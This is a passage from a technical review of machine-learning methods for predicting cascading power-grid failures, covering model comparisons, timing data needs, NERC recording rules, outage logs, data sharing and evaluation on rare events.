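The value of waiting also depends on the speed of the cascade. Operators in Ohio in 2003 could still have acted after three major lines had failed, but those in Spain in 2025 had no time to act after the first large trips. The simulated steps have no length in seconds, so the accuracy figures do not show whether an operator would have time to use the prediction.

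The best model is a hybrid of two others. One is a graph network that treats each line as a node and connects lines that share a bus. The other is Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Biswas and Naeini trained further on the cascades. It receives the flows as text, along with summary figures about the grid. The hybrid combines the scores that the two models give each class:

combined score = g × (graph score) + (1 − g) × (language score)

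A small network chooses g separately for each cascade, between 0.2 and 0.8, so that neither model drops out entirely.

One of the summary figures depends on the order of events. For each line, Biswas and Naeini calculate how far its flow is from the average flow of its neighbours, then add up these differences across the grid. In earlier work they found that this total often reaches a first peak before part of the grid splits off. In the corridor, where all three lines are neighbours, the total is zero while each line carries 80 MW. It rises to 240 MW when the first line fails and 480 MW when the second fails, then drops to zero when the city loses its last line.

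A single snapshot cannot reveal a peak of this kind, because identifying the peak requires a later, lower value. In the corridor, that value appears only after the city has lost power. On average, both the peak and the first split had occurred by step 7.8 on the 118-bus grid and by step 11.4 on the 300-bus grid. The language model observes only four steps, so it often lacks this information.

The table compares the hybrid with simpler models after four observed steps. The first two columns of results give F1 scores, averaged across classes and weighted by class size, for models trained and tested on the same grid. The last two give accuracy on the 300-bus grid for models trained on the 118-bus grid, first without labelled cascades from the larger grid and then after adjustment with 1,000 of them.

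| Model | 118-bus | 300-bus | 118-bus to 300-bus | With 1,000 labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Graph network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Language model, flows only | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Language model with summary figures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
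| Hybrid | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

On the 118-bus grid, a random forest that receives only the flows does as well as the hybrid. Once a model has four observed steps, neither the wiring nor a large language model improves the F1 score on this grid. On the 300-bus grid, the random forest does much worse than the hybrid, while the graph network alone comes close to it. Knowing the connections seems to matter more on the larger grid, although two grids are too few to establish a trend.

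The ranking changes again when models trained on the smaller grid are tested on the 300-bus grid. The graph network, which ranks second when trained on the 300-bus grid, now gets only 56% of cases right. The hybrid gets 72%, just ahead of the language models and the random forest. The hybrid and the graph network had some exposure to the 300-bus grid, because their training also used unlabelled cascades from it to make their internal descriptions of the two grids more alike. The 1,000 labelled cases helped these two models most.

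### Comparing remedies from the same state

An operator in the middle of a cascade needs to know how each available remedy would change what happens next. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, trained a step-by-step model for this purpose. It takes a proposed action as an input, along with the state of the grid:

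ŝ(t + 1) = g(ŝ(t), a(t))

The action a(t) can be to do nothing, to shift generation between power plants, or to reconnect a line.

To learn the effect of an action, the model needs cases that differ only in the action. Liu and Tian created them by replaying simulations. They removed one or two lines from a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, let the cascade begin, and saved the state. They then restarted the simulation from that state eight times, each time with a different first action but the same later changes in demand. Each run then continued for up to five steps without further intervention. They obtained 22,880 runs from 2,860 saved states. Real outage records cannot supply such data, because a grid passes through each state once, with one set of actions.

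The model also receives each line's overflow duration, which is how long the line has been over its limit. This is part of the otherwise hidden state. In the corridor with a two-round delay, the model could use it to determine in which round the 110-MW line trips. The input also includes a countdown for each line until an operator may switch it again.

Liu and Tian handle accumulated error differently from Sevak and colleagues. After the starting state, their model always continues from its own predictions, never from true states. Training starts with one-step forecasts and gradually extends them to five steps. Each step's error counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

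The error in a line's predicted loading averaged 3.0% of its limit after one step, 3.6% after three and 3.7% after five. The error grew slowly, but the later averages exclude runs that had already ended in a total failure of the simulated grid. Most of the error seems to be present from the first step, so improving the one-step prediction would help more than improving how the model handles feedback.

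When choosing a remedy, the order of the predictions matters more than their exact values. Given two different shifts of generation from the same state, the model identified the better one 81% of the time. When Liu and Tian shuffled the actions in the input, this fell to 49%, the level of guessing, so the model uses the action as well as the state. Across all types of action, it ranked 72% of pairs correctly, and its first choice was the best one in 68% of cases.

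A controller then uses the model to operate the simulated grid. At each step, the model predicts five steps ahead for every allowed action. The controller first avoids actions predicted to end in total failure, then those predicted to cause a cascade, and then prefers the one with the lowest predicted peak loading. It carries out only that action, observes the actual new state, and repeats the process. A prediction error therefore affects only one decision, because the next forecast starts from the observed state.

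As a benchmark, Liu and Tian gave the same choices to a controller that looks five steps ahead by running the simulator itself. The table shows the results over 90 test runs.

| | No action | Learned model | Simulator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in total failure | 53.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Runs with a cascade | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Average number of automatic trips | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
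| Actions per run | 0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Without a controller, 48 of the 90 runs ended in total failure. The learned model reduced this to 11 and the simulator-based controller to 10. Five of the runs failed during the initial outage, before either controller could act. The learned model caused no failures in the 42 runs that would have survived without action, and it intervened about half as often as the simulator-based controller. A difference of one run in 90 is too small to rank the two controllers, but both are clearly better than doing nothing.

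In one published case, the controller chose the right action despite a poor forecast. The most heavily loaded line was at 180% of its limit. Reconnecting another line would reduce peak loading over the next five steps to 87%, while the seven other options would all leave it at 176% and lead to a cascade. The model predicted 173% for the reconnection and between 174% and 177% for the others. The reconnection still ranked first, so the controller chose it. An operator reading the same forecast would have concluded that no option made much difference. The predicted advantage over the next-best option was 1.4 percentage points, less than the model's average error of 1.7 points in predicting an action's effect on peak loading.

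Liu and Tian argue that a reliable order is enough when the controller observes the grid again after every action. Their results support this for a small simulated grid with accurate and immediate measurements. They have not tested larger grids, measurement errors or communication delays, and they do not state how many minutes a step lasts. On a grid with 20 lines, an operator could run the simulator directly instead. The learned model would be more useful on a grid too large to simulate in time, where there are also many more possible actions.

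## What data on the timing of failures would be needed

Most step-by-step models use steps of no fixed length, so they do not predict how many minutes an operator has left. To predict times, a model needs training data that records when each failure happened. The precision required depends on how fast each stage of the cascade unfolds, because a line takes minutes to overheat but a grid can split apart in seconds.

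### How often to measure

Regular readings can represent an oscillation only if there are at least two per cycle. The first oscillation before the Iberian blackout had a frequency of 0.63 Hz, or one cycle about every 1.6 seconds. Control rooms often receive readings every four seconds, or about once every two and a half cycles, which is too infrequent to represent that oscillation.

Suppose the flow on a line swings steadily by 100 MW above and below its average, and is read every four seconds. If the first reading falls on a peak, the first five readings are 100, −99, 97, −93 and 88 MW from the average, which look like a swing that is dying out, with a period of about eight seconds. If the readings start a quarter of a cycle later, they are 0, 13, −25, 37 and −48 MW, which look like a swing that is growing. The second Iberian oscillation, at 0.21 Hz, is also too fast for four-second readings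 and would look like a swing with a period of 25 seconds.

At 30 readings per second, each cycle of the 0.63 Hz swing has about 48 readings. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023), which explains the North American rules for recording disturbances, sets 30 per second as the minimum for dynamics between 0.1 and 20 Hz. By the two-per-cycle rule, that rate reaches only 15 Hz, and dynamics at 20 Hz would need more than 40 readings per second. Thirty is ample for swings between regions, which are far slower.

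Trips are single events, so the precision of their time stamps matters more than a sampling rate. In a log kept to the minute, two trips one second apart have the same time stamp 59 times out of 60. Rounding to the nearest minute would put the three large Spanish trips and the final separation from France all at 12:33. It would also give the six lines that tripped within 2.4 seconds in 2003 the same time, leaving 720 possible orders.

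NERC requires the clocks in recording equipment to be within 2 milliseconds of universal time. With two such clocks, the order of two events is certain if their time stamps are more than 4 milliseconds apart. But the rule covers only the clocks, and delays in measuring an event can add to the error.

Tracking separation requires much more accurate clocks, because separation appears as a growing difference in voltage angle between two parts of the grid. At 60 Hz, the voltage completes a 360-degree cycle every 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock error of 2 milliseconds shifts the measured angle by 43 degrees. To keep the error below one degree, the clock must be accurate to about 46 microseconds. Phasor measurement units, sensors that report voltage and current many times a second, achieve this by taking their time from satellites.

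Slow overloads are easier to track. With the ten-minute heating constant from the corridor example, a line completes less than 1% of its temperature change in four seconds, so ordinary control-room readings are frequent enough. The length of the record matters more. After 30 minutes, only about 5% of any difference in starting temperature remains, so half an hour of past currents, together with the weather, would distinguish the warm corridor from the cool one.

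Voltage drift involves processes that act at different speeds. Albustami and Taha give typical delays of 30 to 120 seconds before a transformer changes its tap, the setting that adjusts its voltage ratio. Generators' automatic voltage regulators respond within a few hundred milliseconds. In the 2,000-bus simulation, relays disconnected plants after one second above 110% of nominal voltage or 0.16 seconds above 120%. With one reading per second, a rise lasting 0.16 seconds would have a 16% chance of being recorded, while 30 readings per second would include four or five during the rise.

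| Stage | What to record | Rate or precision |
|---|---|---|
| Slow overload | Current on each line and the weather along it | Every few seconds, starting 30 minutes before the trigger |
| Voltage drift | Voltage where each relay measures it, reactive power, transformer taps, reactors in service | At least 30 per second, since fast trips can follow without warning |
| Oscillation | Power, voltage and frequency at several distant points | At least 30 per second |
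| Relay trips | Start and reset of each relay timer, trip signal, opening of the breaker | Time stamps accurate to 1 or 2 milliseconds |
| Separation | Voltage angle and frequency on both sides of the split | At least 30 per second, with clocks accurate to about 50 microseconds |

### What grids already record

Control rooms collect flows, voltages and switch positions from most transmission substations every few seconds. This telemetry is good enough to track slow overloads, such as those in the Czech Republic in July 2025, which ENTSO-E found began to grow a couple of minutes after the first line tripped. But the readings from different substations are not all taken at the same instant, and grid operators rarely release them.

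Phasor measurement units and similar recorders are fast enough to record oscillations, but they cover only part of a grid. NERC's rules require recordings from at least one piece of equipment in each control area, plus one more for every 3,000 MW of peak demand. An area with a peak of 60,000 MW could therefore have recordings from as few as 21 pieces of equipment, unless its large generators and critical lines require more. The rules cover individual generators above 500 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which make up about 12.5% of North American units but 47% of capacity. They require a recording at only one end of a line.

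A phasor measurement unit also calculates each value from a short stretch of waveform. If that stretch lasts 80 milliseconds and the time stamp marks its middle, a reading stamped 30 milliseconds before a trip includes 10 milliseconds of waveform from after it. Modern Power Systems reports this difficulty at Badajoz, where the recorded voltage was 435.4 kV when the first line tripped. The loss of generation may already have affected that value, so the reading alone is not enough to determine whether high voltage caused the trip or followed it.

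Fault recorders start saving the waveform when a voltage or current passes a set limit. NERC requires 16 samples per cycle for at least 30 cycles, or half a second at 60 Hz. It requires recorders at only about a fifth of the buses above a threshold for short-circuit power. NERC argues that complete coverage is neither practical nor necessary, because engineers can reconstruct a disturbance from selected points. Experts can spend months filling in the gaps for an investigation, but a training set would need the same reconstruction for thousands of events.

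Owners have to keep these recordings for only ten days. That is long enough after a blackout, when investigators usually request the data within a day or two. If a disturbance dies out and nobody requests the data, the recordings may be lost. NERC describes longer storage as expensive and unnecessary. But 100 phasor measurement units that each report 20 four-byte values 30 times a second produce only about 21 gigabytes a day, or under 8 terabytes a year, so cost is not a strong reason to delete this part of the data.

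Wind, solar and battery plants had weaker monitoring. NERC's *PRC-028-1 Technical Rationale* (2024) cites several disturbances, including one during the Blue Cut Fire in California, in which these plants did not record enough data to explain how they responded. NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources* sets stricter rules for them, requiring 64 waveform samples per cycle, 60 dynamic records per second and 20 days of storage. Most clocks must be accurate to 1 millisecond, but those in individual inverters and wind turbines may be off by 100 milliseconds, so the order in which two of these units tripped is uncertain if their recorded times are less than 200 milliseconds apart. The rules leave out most plants below 20 MVA, including rooftop solar.

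Outage logs cover much longer periods with much less detail. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), whose log Zhou and colleagues used for their influence graph, publishes a file for every year since 1999 in its *Outage and Reliability Reports*. Each entry gives the start and end of an outage to the minute, the equipment and its nominal voltage, the cause and any megawatts lost. An automatic outage of a 115-kV line on 13 September 2026, for example, is listed as starting and ending at 13:04, with a duration of 0 minutes. The log contains no flows, measured voltages or relay settings.

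Carrington, Dobson and Wang (2021), in *Transmission grid outage statistics extracted from a web page logging outages*, built a second public record from the website of New York's grid operator. Every five minutes, the website lists all equipment out of service, producing about 12.6 million entries a year for each type of data. From 12 years of these lists, the researchers extracted 9,600 automatic line outages, with start times to the nearest minute.

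This method probably misses line outages that begin and end between two checks, like BPA's 0-minute one. The website also does not mark which outages were automatic, so Carrington and colleagues counted an outage as automatic if the schedule showed no outage of the same equipment within an hour. A line that trips just before its planned maintenance therefore counts as scheduled. The researchers also could not extract usable repair times.

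NERC's outage database, the Transmission Availability Data System, covers far more of North America than either log. NERC publishes summaries from it but keeps the individual records confidential.

| Record | Time resolution | Coverage | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room telemetry | Every few seconds | Most transmission equipment | Confidential |
| Phasor measurement units and other dynamic recorders | 30 or more records per second | Selected lines and large generators | Mostly confidential |
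| Fault recorders | 960 or more samples per second, in short bursts | Selected buses | Mostly confidential |
| BPA outage log | One minute | One utility, since 1999 | Public |
| New York outage log | One minute, from checks every five minutes | One state and some neighbouring areas | Public |
| NERC outage database | One minute | Much of North America | Public summaries only |

Only the confidential sources in the table are precise enough for the fast stages, and a researcher would need several of them for the same event, with synchronized clocks.

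### What the Iberian investigators could not obtain

The inquiry into the 2025 blackout could not assemble a complete record, even though it had far better access than any researcher could expect. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the investigation's official page, lists a legally mandated panel of 49 experts, 16 meetings over ten months, and letters requesting data from the Spanish government and the grid operator Red Eléctrica.

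According to Modern Power Systems, companies in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, but several Spanish distribution companies and generator owners did not. The same panel requested data from all three countries, so the difference probably had more to do with equipment and organisation in Spain than with the questions.

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigation panel's explanation that it could not identify why some generators had tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. The panel also could not determine the exact order of many events, because some data lacked accurate time stamps. A model trained on the published sequence would therefore learn some of the investigators' estimates as if they were measurements.

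Citing the final report, Albustami and Taha note that recordings from distribution networks were also scarce. Many of the relays that mattered were on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, where voltage can differ from that on the main grid. In some cases, investigators had no voltage measurement even from the point where the plant joined the grid.

Information on relay settings was incomplete and inconsistent. ENTSO-E found that many actual settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, so filling the gaps with the required settings could introduce errors. Albustami and Taha's tests with uncertain relay data showed that even small errors matter.

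ENTSO-E had the least data on generators smaller than 1 MW, such as rooftop solar systems. It could only estimate how much of their output was lost, with the help of trip reports from one inverter company. This is why the panel could not explain the extra 317 MW that local networks drew in the minute before the large trips. Lost solar output and higher demand look the same from the transmission grid, but a model would need to tell them apart to predict what happens next.

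Records of how conventional power plants controlled voltage were too coarse to show whether a plant responded during a voltage rise that lasted less than a minute. Under the Spanish rules, samples were taken every five minutes, and a plant met its obligation if 9 of the 12 samples in an hour were acceptable. S&P Global reported that the blackout also delayed the full data for that day and the next, because Red Eléctrica's measuring equipment failed when it lost power.

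### Timed data from simulators

A simulator can record every time exactly, including the state of every relay timer. The available datasets use this advantage only in part.

PSML (Power System Machine Learning), a public dataset from 2022, contains minute-by-minute data on demand, renewable output and weather. It also contains simulated grid measurements, at millisecond resolution, around short circuits, trips and forced oscillations. These measurements show how voltages and power swing, which a power-flow snapshot leaves out. But each scenario centres on a single disturbance that a model has to detect, classify or locate. The dataset does not follow a chain of trips from one relay to the next or record relay timers.

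Grid2Op, an open simulator from the French grid operator RTE, represents a cascade more closely. It usually advances in five-minute steps and lets a controller change the grid at each step. It records how long each line has been overloaded, the same kind of variable that Liu and Tian gave their model, and how long an operator must wait before switching a line again. It also records planned maintenance and every controller action. These data supply some of the hidden state and later actions that a snapshot omits, but not conductor temperature, generator swings or faulty relays.

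Grid2Op's five-minute time step is too long for the fast stages of a cascade. When a line trips, the simulator recomputes the flows and trips further lines within the same step, so a whole cascade can happen with no simulated time passing. The cascade in the 2011 blackout lasted 11 minutes, or just over two steps, and the Iberian cascade would fit inside one.

*Structured Power Grid Simulation Dataset for Machine Learning* uses Grid2Op to label states by the time left before a failure. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues used it in a 2024 paper on predicting when an automatic controller will lose control of the grid. Its four classes are survival and failure in one, three or five steps, which are 5, 15 or 25 minutes at the usual step length. These labels give an actual time to failure that is long enough for an operator to act. But they depend on the controller as well as the grid. A better controller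 might have saved some of the states labelled as failures, so a model trained on one controller may give wrong warnings for another.

Larger datasets do not necessarily record when failures happen. *HydraGNN_OPF_GFM_2026* (Lupo Pasini, 2026) provides data for grids with 14 to 13,659 buses, and its largest grid has far more buses than PowerGraph's largest. The data contain optimal generator settings and the effects of single outages. They are useful for learning power flow across many grids, but they are not designed for learning the timing of a cascade.

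A dynamic simulator could produce the missing data in a manageable amount of time. At the 53 seconds per case that Dai and colleagues measured on a 200-bus grid, simulating 100,000 double outages would take 61 days on one computer or about 15 hours on 100. Each run could save the time of every trip and the state of every timer. To imitate hidden conditions, researchers could randomly choose the starting temperature of the lines, a few wrong relay settings and the operator's delay, and save those as well. Repeating the same snapshot and trigger with different random values would show how widely the outcomes vary, which existing cascade datasets cannot show.

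### A usable dataset, field by field

The table lists what a dataset for predicting the timing of cascades would contain, whether from a real grid or a simulator.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Timed events | Equipment, type of event, time, possible error in the time, cause, whether the time was measured or estimated |
| State series | Flows, voltages, angles, frequency and reactive power, each at its own rate |
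| Grid model | Connections, ratings and reactances, with the dates on which they were valid |
| Relays | Quantity measured, place of measurement, limit, delay, reset level, equipment disconnected |
| Relay timers | Time each timer started, reset or ran out |
| Operator actions | Time of the decision, the order and its completion, and any automatic scheme ready to act |
| Weather | Temperature, wind and lightning near each line |
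| Near misses | The same fields for disturbances that did not spread, with the rule for choosing them |

The dataset needs to store the possible error in each trip time because the sources differ so much. A time from BPA's log might be off by 30 seconds, and one from a modern recorder by 2 milliseconds. A training program can then learn from the order of two trips only when the errors are small enough to make that order clear. The dataset also has to show which equipment nobody was monitoring, so that a missing recording is not mistaken for a line that did not trip.

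The time series of grid states should use several sampling rates, since a single rate would either record more data than needed or be too slow to capture fast changes. Waveform data are needed only around the times when equipment trips.

A grid also changes while the data is being collected. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017) analyses 42,561 automatic and planned line outages over 14 years and cautions that statistics from such a period are averages over a changing grid. A dated grid model for every event would let a researcher tell whether a line stopped tripping because conditions improved or because its owner rebuilt it.

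For each relay, Albustami and Taha's method needs the measurement location, the limit, the delay and the equipment it disconnects. The reset level also affects timing. In their 2,000-bus simulation, an overvoltage relay with a limit of 110% reset only when the voltage fell below 107.8%. If the voltage rises to 111%, dips briefly to 109% and rises again, the timer keeps running. A model without the reset level would restart the timer at the dip and predict the trip too late. The record should contain the setting actually in use, which can differ from the intended one, as it did at the Ramon transformer in 2011.

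Relay timers rarely need to be recorded continuously. If a relay with a one-second delay starts timing at 12:33:16.2 and does not reset, it will trip at 12:33:17.2, and its state at any moment in between can be calculated from the start time and the delay.

Each operator action needs more than one timestamp. An operator may decide at 14:00 to cut demand, give the order at 14:02, and see the cut completed at 14:09. If the dataset contains only the completion time, a model cannot learn how late a decision can be made and still help. Simulator replays, as in Liu and Tian's experiment, can add the likely results of actions that nobody took.

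Weather affects both the first outage and those that follow. Wind cools a conductor, so a current that is safe on a windy afternoon can be dangerous on a still one. Lightning can cause several separate outages within minutes, which a model without weather data could misclassify as a cascade. The cause codes in BPA's log help, but they record the dispatcher's judgement of each outage and do not describe conditions along the other lines.

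Near misses, which are disturbances that could have spread but did not, such as an overload that passes before its relay trips, are common. Carrington and colleagues found that 84% of cascades in the New York data ended with the first group of outages. Many near misses also occurred on the morning of the Iberian blackout. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, describes repeated oscillations, large and rapid voltage changes, and voltages that rose into the emergency range at several places in Spain. Recordings of those hours would show how the grid recovered several times before it failed.

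A model trained without near misses cannot learn what stops a cascade, and it will overestimate how often one starts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 disturbances spread. If an archive keeps all 100 of these and a random 100 of the other 9,900, half of the disturbances in it will have spread. If the archive records that it kept one in 99 of the harmless disturbances, a researcher can count each harmless one 99 times and recover the true rate of 1%.

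### Rare events and confidential records

Even perfect records would contain few large cascades. BPA's log contains about 15 with ten or more generations in 14 years, or roughly one a year. At that rate, collecting 1,000 would take one utility more than 900 years, and 100 similar utilities more than nine years. Real records will probably be more useful for testing and adjusting models than for training them from scratch. Small cascades and near misses are frequent enough to reveal wrong relay settings, typical operator delays and clock errors, which researchers can build into their simulators.

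Pooling data from many utilities is difficult because the most useful fields are also the most sensitive. A list of relay limits and line flows could help an attacker choose which lines to cut. Owners may also fear being blamed for a wrong relay setting. Carrington and colleagues note that researchers sometimes get detailed records under non-disclosure agreements that allow them to publish only general results. Others then cannot check the work or improve on it.

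Removing substation names from outage data offers limited protection. Carrington and colleagues replaced them with the names of jazz musicians in their printed examples, although the data were already public. Each outage entry lists both ends of a line, and the researchers reconstructed a connected network of 1,139 buses from these entries alone. Someone could match the shape of a renamed network to a public map of the power lines and recover many of the real names.

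Hiding the date is easier, because an archive can shift all the times in one cascade by the same secret amount and keep every interval intact. The archive would have to attach the weather data before shifting the times, because nobody could match them afterwards. The shift would make ordinary disturbances harder to identify, but it would not hide a famous blackout, whose sequence of failures is already public.

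A more secure option is to keep the data in one place and let researchers send their programs to it. Staff would check the results for sensitive details before releasing them. A body such as NERC, which already collects outage reports from many companies, could run this service. Different groups could also test their models on the same hidden cases. But researchers could not inspect the failures closely, which is often how they find errors in a model or its data.

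Utilities could instead use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling records. Each company trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to its weights. This keeps the raw records on site, but a model can memorise rare examples, such as large cascades. The companies would also first have to agree on common fields and units. In the 2003 investigation, for example, thousands of fault recordings arrived without a common way of naming the files, and investigators struggled to work out which utility and device each had come from, according to NERC's account.

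Statistics are the easiest data to share. Carrington and colleagues published the distributions of cascade size, length and spread on the network so that others could check their simulators against real cascades. Utilities could add the distribution of times between trips at little risk. Researchers could then adjust a simulator of an artificial grid until its cascades have similar timing, and publish all the simulated data. Albustami and Taha already publish their code and results for an artificial 2,000-bus grid. Because only the statistics would match, a simulator could reproduce the usual intervals between trips and still trip the wrong lines.

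Owners might also be more willing to contribute if the data could not be used to blame them. ENTSO-E's panel states that its report does not assign liability, and an archive could adopt a similar rule.

### When gas, phone and road networks fail too

Some cascades spread from the electricity grid to other systems and back again. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze equipment at power plants and gas facilities while demand for heating rose. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have started to disconnect more generators. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts in demand that eventually reached 20,000 MW.

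A joint inquiry by federal and regional reliability staff, published that November, found that these cuts, which saved the grid from a frequency collapse, also disconnected gas wells and processing plants, many of which were not on the lists of critical customers. Gas production fell, so power plants that were already short of fuel received even less, which made it harder to restore power.

To learn how gas shortages and power cuts worsen each other, a model would need to separate gas lost to freezing from gas lost to power cuts, which requires knowing the order of events. Daily gas totals are too coarse for this. The standard US gas day runs from 9:00 to 9:00 Central Time, and ERCOT's cuts began at about 1:20 on 15 February, so a total for that gas day would combine more than 16 hours before the cuts with less than eight hours after they began. Readings of pipeline pressure and plant output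 every few minutes would be enough, because gas moves slowly and pipelines hold some in reserve. The gas and electricity industries would both have to store times in universal time to avoid confusing gas days with calendar days.

The dataset would also need a record of each dependency:

- the supplier and the customer, such as a particular substation and the gas plant it feeds
- the amount of supply that the customer needs to keep working
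- any backup, and how long it lasts
- the customer's priority when operators cut demand
- the date when someone last checked the entry

Backup power can hide a dependency by delaying the second failure. Suppose a mobile phone mast loses grid power at 14:00 and fails at 18:00, when its four-hour battery runs out. The one-hour rule that Zhou and colleagues used to separate cascades would treat the two failures as unrelated, although the first caused the second. A model could account for the delay if the data included the battery life.

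Current work on connected networks mostly leaves out such delays. *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* (Tang, Piao and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph neural network trained on electricity, road and communication networks together. Given the nodes that fail first, the model predicts which nodes will have failed by the end of the cascade. The data record each node as either working or failed, so they cannot represent a battery that is running down or a pipeline that is losing pressure.

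On simulated cascades that began with up to 20 failed nodes, the model had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the next best method. This is good evidence that links between networks help to predict the final extent of a failure in that simulator. But the model applies the one-shot approach to a larger system, so it has the same limits for an operator who needs to know what will fail next and when.

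Tang and colleagues also tested the model on what they call a real-world dataset, where its F1 score was 0.88. The maps of the power, communications and road networks are real, and the 684 cascades come from BPA's outage log. But that log covers only electrical equipment, so the phone mast and road failures presumably follow from assumed links to the power grid. If so, the scores of 0.89 for communications and 0.84 for roads measure how well the model learned those assumptions. Testing it on observed failures in those two networks would require outage logs from phone companies and road authorities for the same hours as the power failures, along with the battery life of each mast and set of traffic lights.

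## Testing predictors on other grids and on rare events

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from simulated cases that resemble the training data and contain far more cascades than a real grid would produce. A high score is weak evidence of how well a model would work in a control room unless cascades were rare and the grid changed in the test, as they would in practice.

### When cascades are rare

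Suppose a model checks 100,000 grid states, of which one in 1,000 leads to a cascade. The model has a recall (also called sensitivity) of 99% and a specificity of 99%. It detects 99 of the 100 cascades but also raises 999 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless states. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

The general formula is

precision = R p / (R p + (1 − S)(1 − p))

where R is recall, S is specificity and p is the share of cases that lead to a cascade. The table applies it to the same model at different values of p.

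| Share of cases with a cascade | Precision |
|---|---|
| 51.9% (PI-GN-JODE's 24-bus data) | 99.1% |
| 16.0% (PI-GN-JODE's 118-bus data) | 95.0% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

The first two shares are high because Sevak and colleagues enriched their data with cascades. They kept only outages that pushed at least one remaining branch above a minimum loading, and they chose heavily loaded branches more often as triggers. On the 118-bus grid they also raised demand by up to 60%. This is sensible for training, since a model needs examples of cascades. But when the test cases come from the same enriched data, precision and F1 look much better than they would in use. Specificity may look worse than it would in use, because the harmless cases left after this selection are probably harder to classify than those in ordinary operation.

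Low precision can be acceptable, depending on what each alarm triggers. In the example, an alarm raises the chance of a cascade from 0.1% to 9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 99,000. A false alarm wastes only computing time if it starts a detailed simulation, but if operators cut demand after every alarm, ten out of eleven cuts are unnecessary. A model that checked the grid every five minutes would raise nearly three false alarms a day.

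If one state in 1,000 leads to a cascade, a model needs a specificity of about 99.99% for nine in ten of its alarms to be correct. Confirming this takes a very large test set. If a model raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. PI-GN-JODE's 118-bus test set has 3,000 cases, about 2,500 of them harmless, so even a run with no false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 0.12%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

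### Four tests called generalisation

Papers use the word "generalisation" for at least four different tests.

| Test | What is new to the model | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| New operating points on the same grid | Supply and demand, sometimes the trigger | The model has learned one simulator's behaviour on one grid |
| Retraining on another simulator's data | Nothing, because the model learns the new data first | The design suits more than one dataset |
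| Zero-shot use on another grid | The grid | The model has learned something that different grids share |
| Replay of a real event | Real measurements and a real outcome | The training cases were realistic enough for that event |

"Zero-shot" means that the model receives no labelled examples from the new grid before the test.

PI-GN-JODE was retrained on PowerGraph before it performed well there, so the result supports the design but does not test the weights learned from the first simulator. A harder test would be to train a model on one simulator's cascades and score it on another's. Simulators often predict different line failures for the same grid, so even a model that perfectly reproduced the simulator it was trained on could do badly.

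*Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention* (Zhou, Li and Lu, 2026) uses CG-CAE, a model built for unfamiliar grids, to rank lines by how exposed they are to cascades. The next table compares this study with the main ones from earlier sections.

| Study or model | Hardest test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| PowerGraph benchmark models | New pairings of demand and outage | The same demand patterns and outages can also appear in training |
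| Chadaga and colleagues | New operating points | One network for each grid |
| Liu and Tian | New operating points | A grid with only 20 lines |
| PI-GN-JODE | New operating points, and retraining | No test on an unfamiliar grid |
| Xiang and colleagues | The same grid with one line removed | Large errors when demand changed |
| Titz and colleagues (2022) | Zero-shot | Single outages, not cascades |
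| Jhun and colleagues | Zero-shot | Cascades that do not follow power flow |
| Biswas and Naeini | Zero-shot | Some models trained on unlabelled cascades from the new grid |
| CG-CAE | Zero-shot | Needs completed cascades from the new grid |

None of the studies in the table reports replaying a recorded blackout. Tang and colleagues came closer by using cascades from BPA's outage log, as did other researchers who built an influence graph from the same log. But most of those cascades were small, and the log contains no flows or voltages, so it cannot supply the snapshot that most predictors need.

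A replay can also easily give the model an unfair advantage. Investigators of the 2003 blackout reconstructed the state of the Ohio grid from far more data than FirstEnergy's operators had at the time. A fair replay would give the model only the data that had reached the control room, including estimates up to 30 minutes old. The developers would have to finalize the model before the replay, because they already know how the event ended.

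A test that replays only blackouts cannot measure false alarms, because a model that predicts a blackout every time would pass. The test also has to include ordinary days and near misses. Recognising a few blackouts also proves little about recall. A model with only a 37% chance of recognising each blackout would still recognise all three of the blackouts described earlier about one time in 20.

### CG-CAE and the ranking of vulnerable lines

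CG-CAE (Cross-Grid Cascade Attention Exposure) works from completed cascades. For each line, it receives only the round in which the line failed, with 1 for a line that triggered the cascade and 0 for a line that stayed in service. In the three-line corridor at 240 MW, the inputs are 1 for the 100-MW line, 2 for the 110-MW line and 3 for the 130-MW line. Zhou and colleagues left out flows and ratings because these would need rescaling for every grid and may not be available.

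The model treats each line as a node and connects two lines if they share a bus. It turns each round number into a learned list of numbers, h, and then updates these lists in steps. In each step, a graph attention layer combines the lists of each line's neighbours into a message, using learned weights that add up to 1. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a component that controls how much a network remembers, then blends the message into the old description:

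h(t) = (1 − z) h(t − 1) + z h̃(t)

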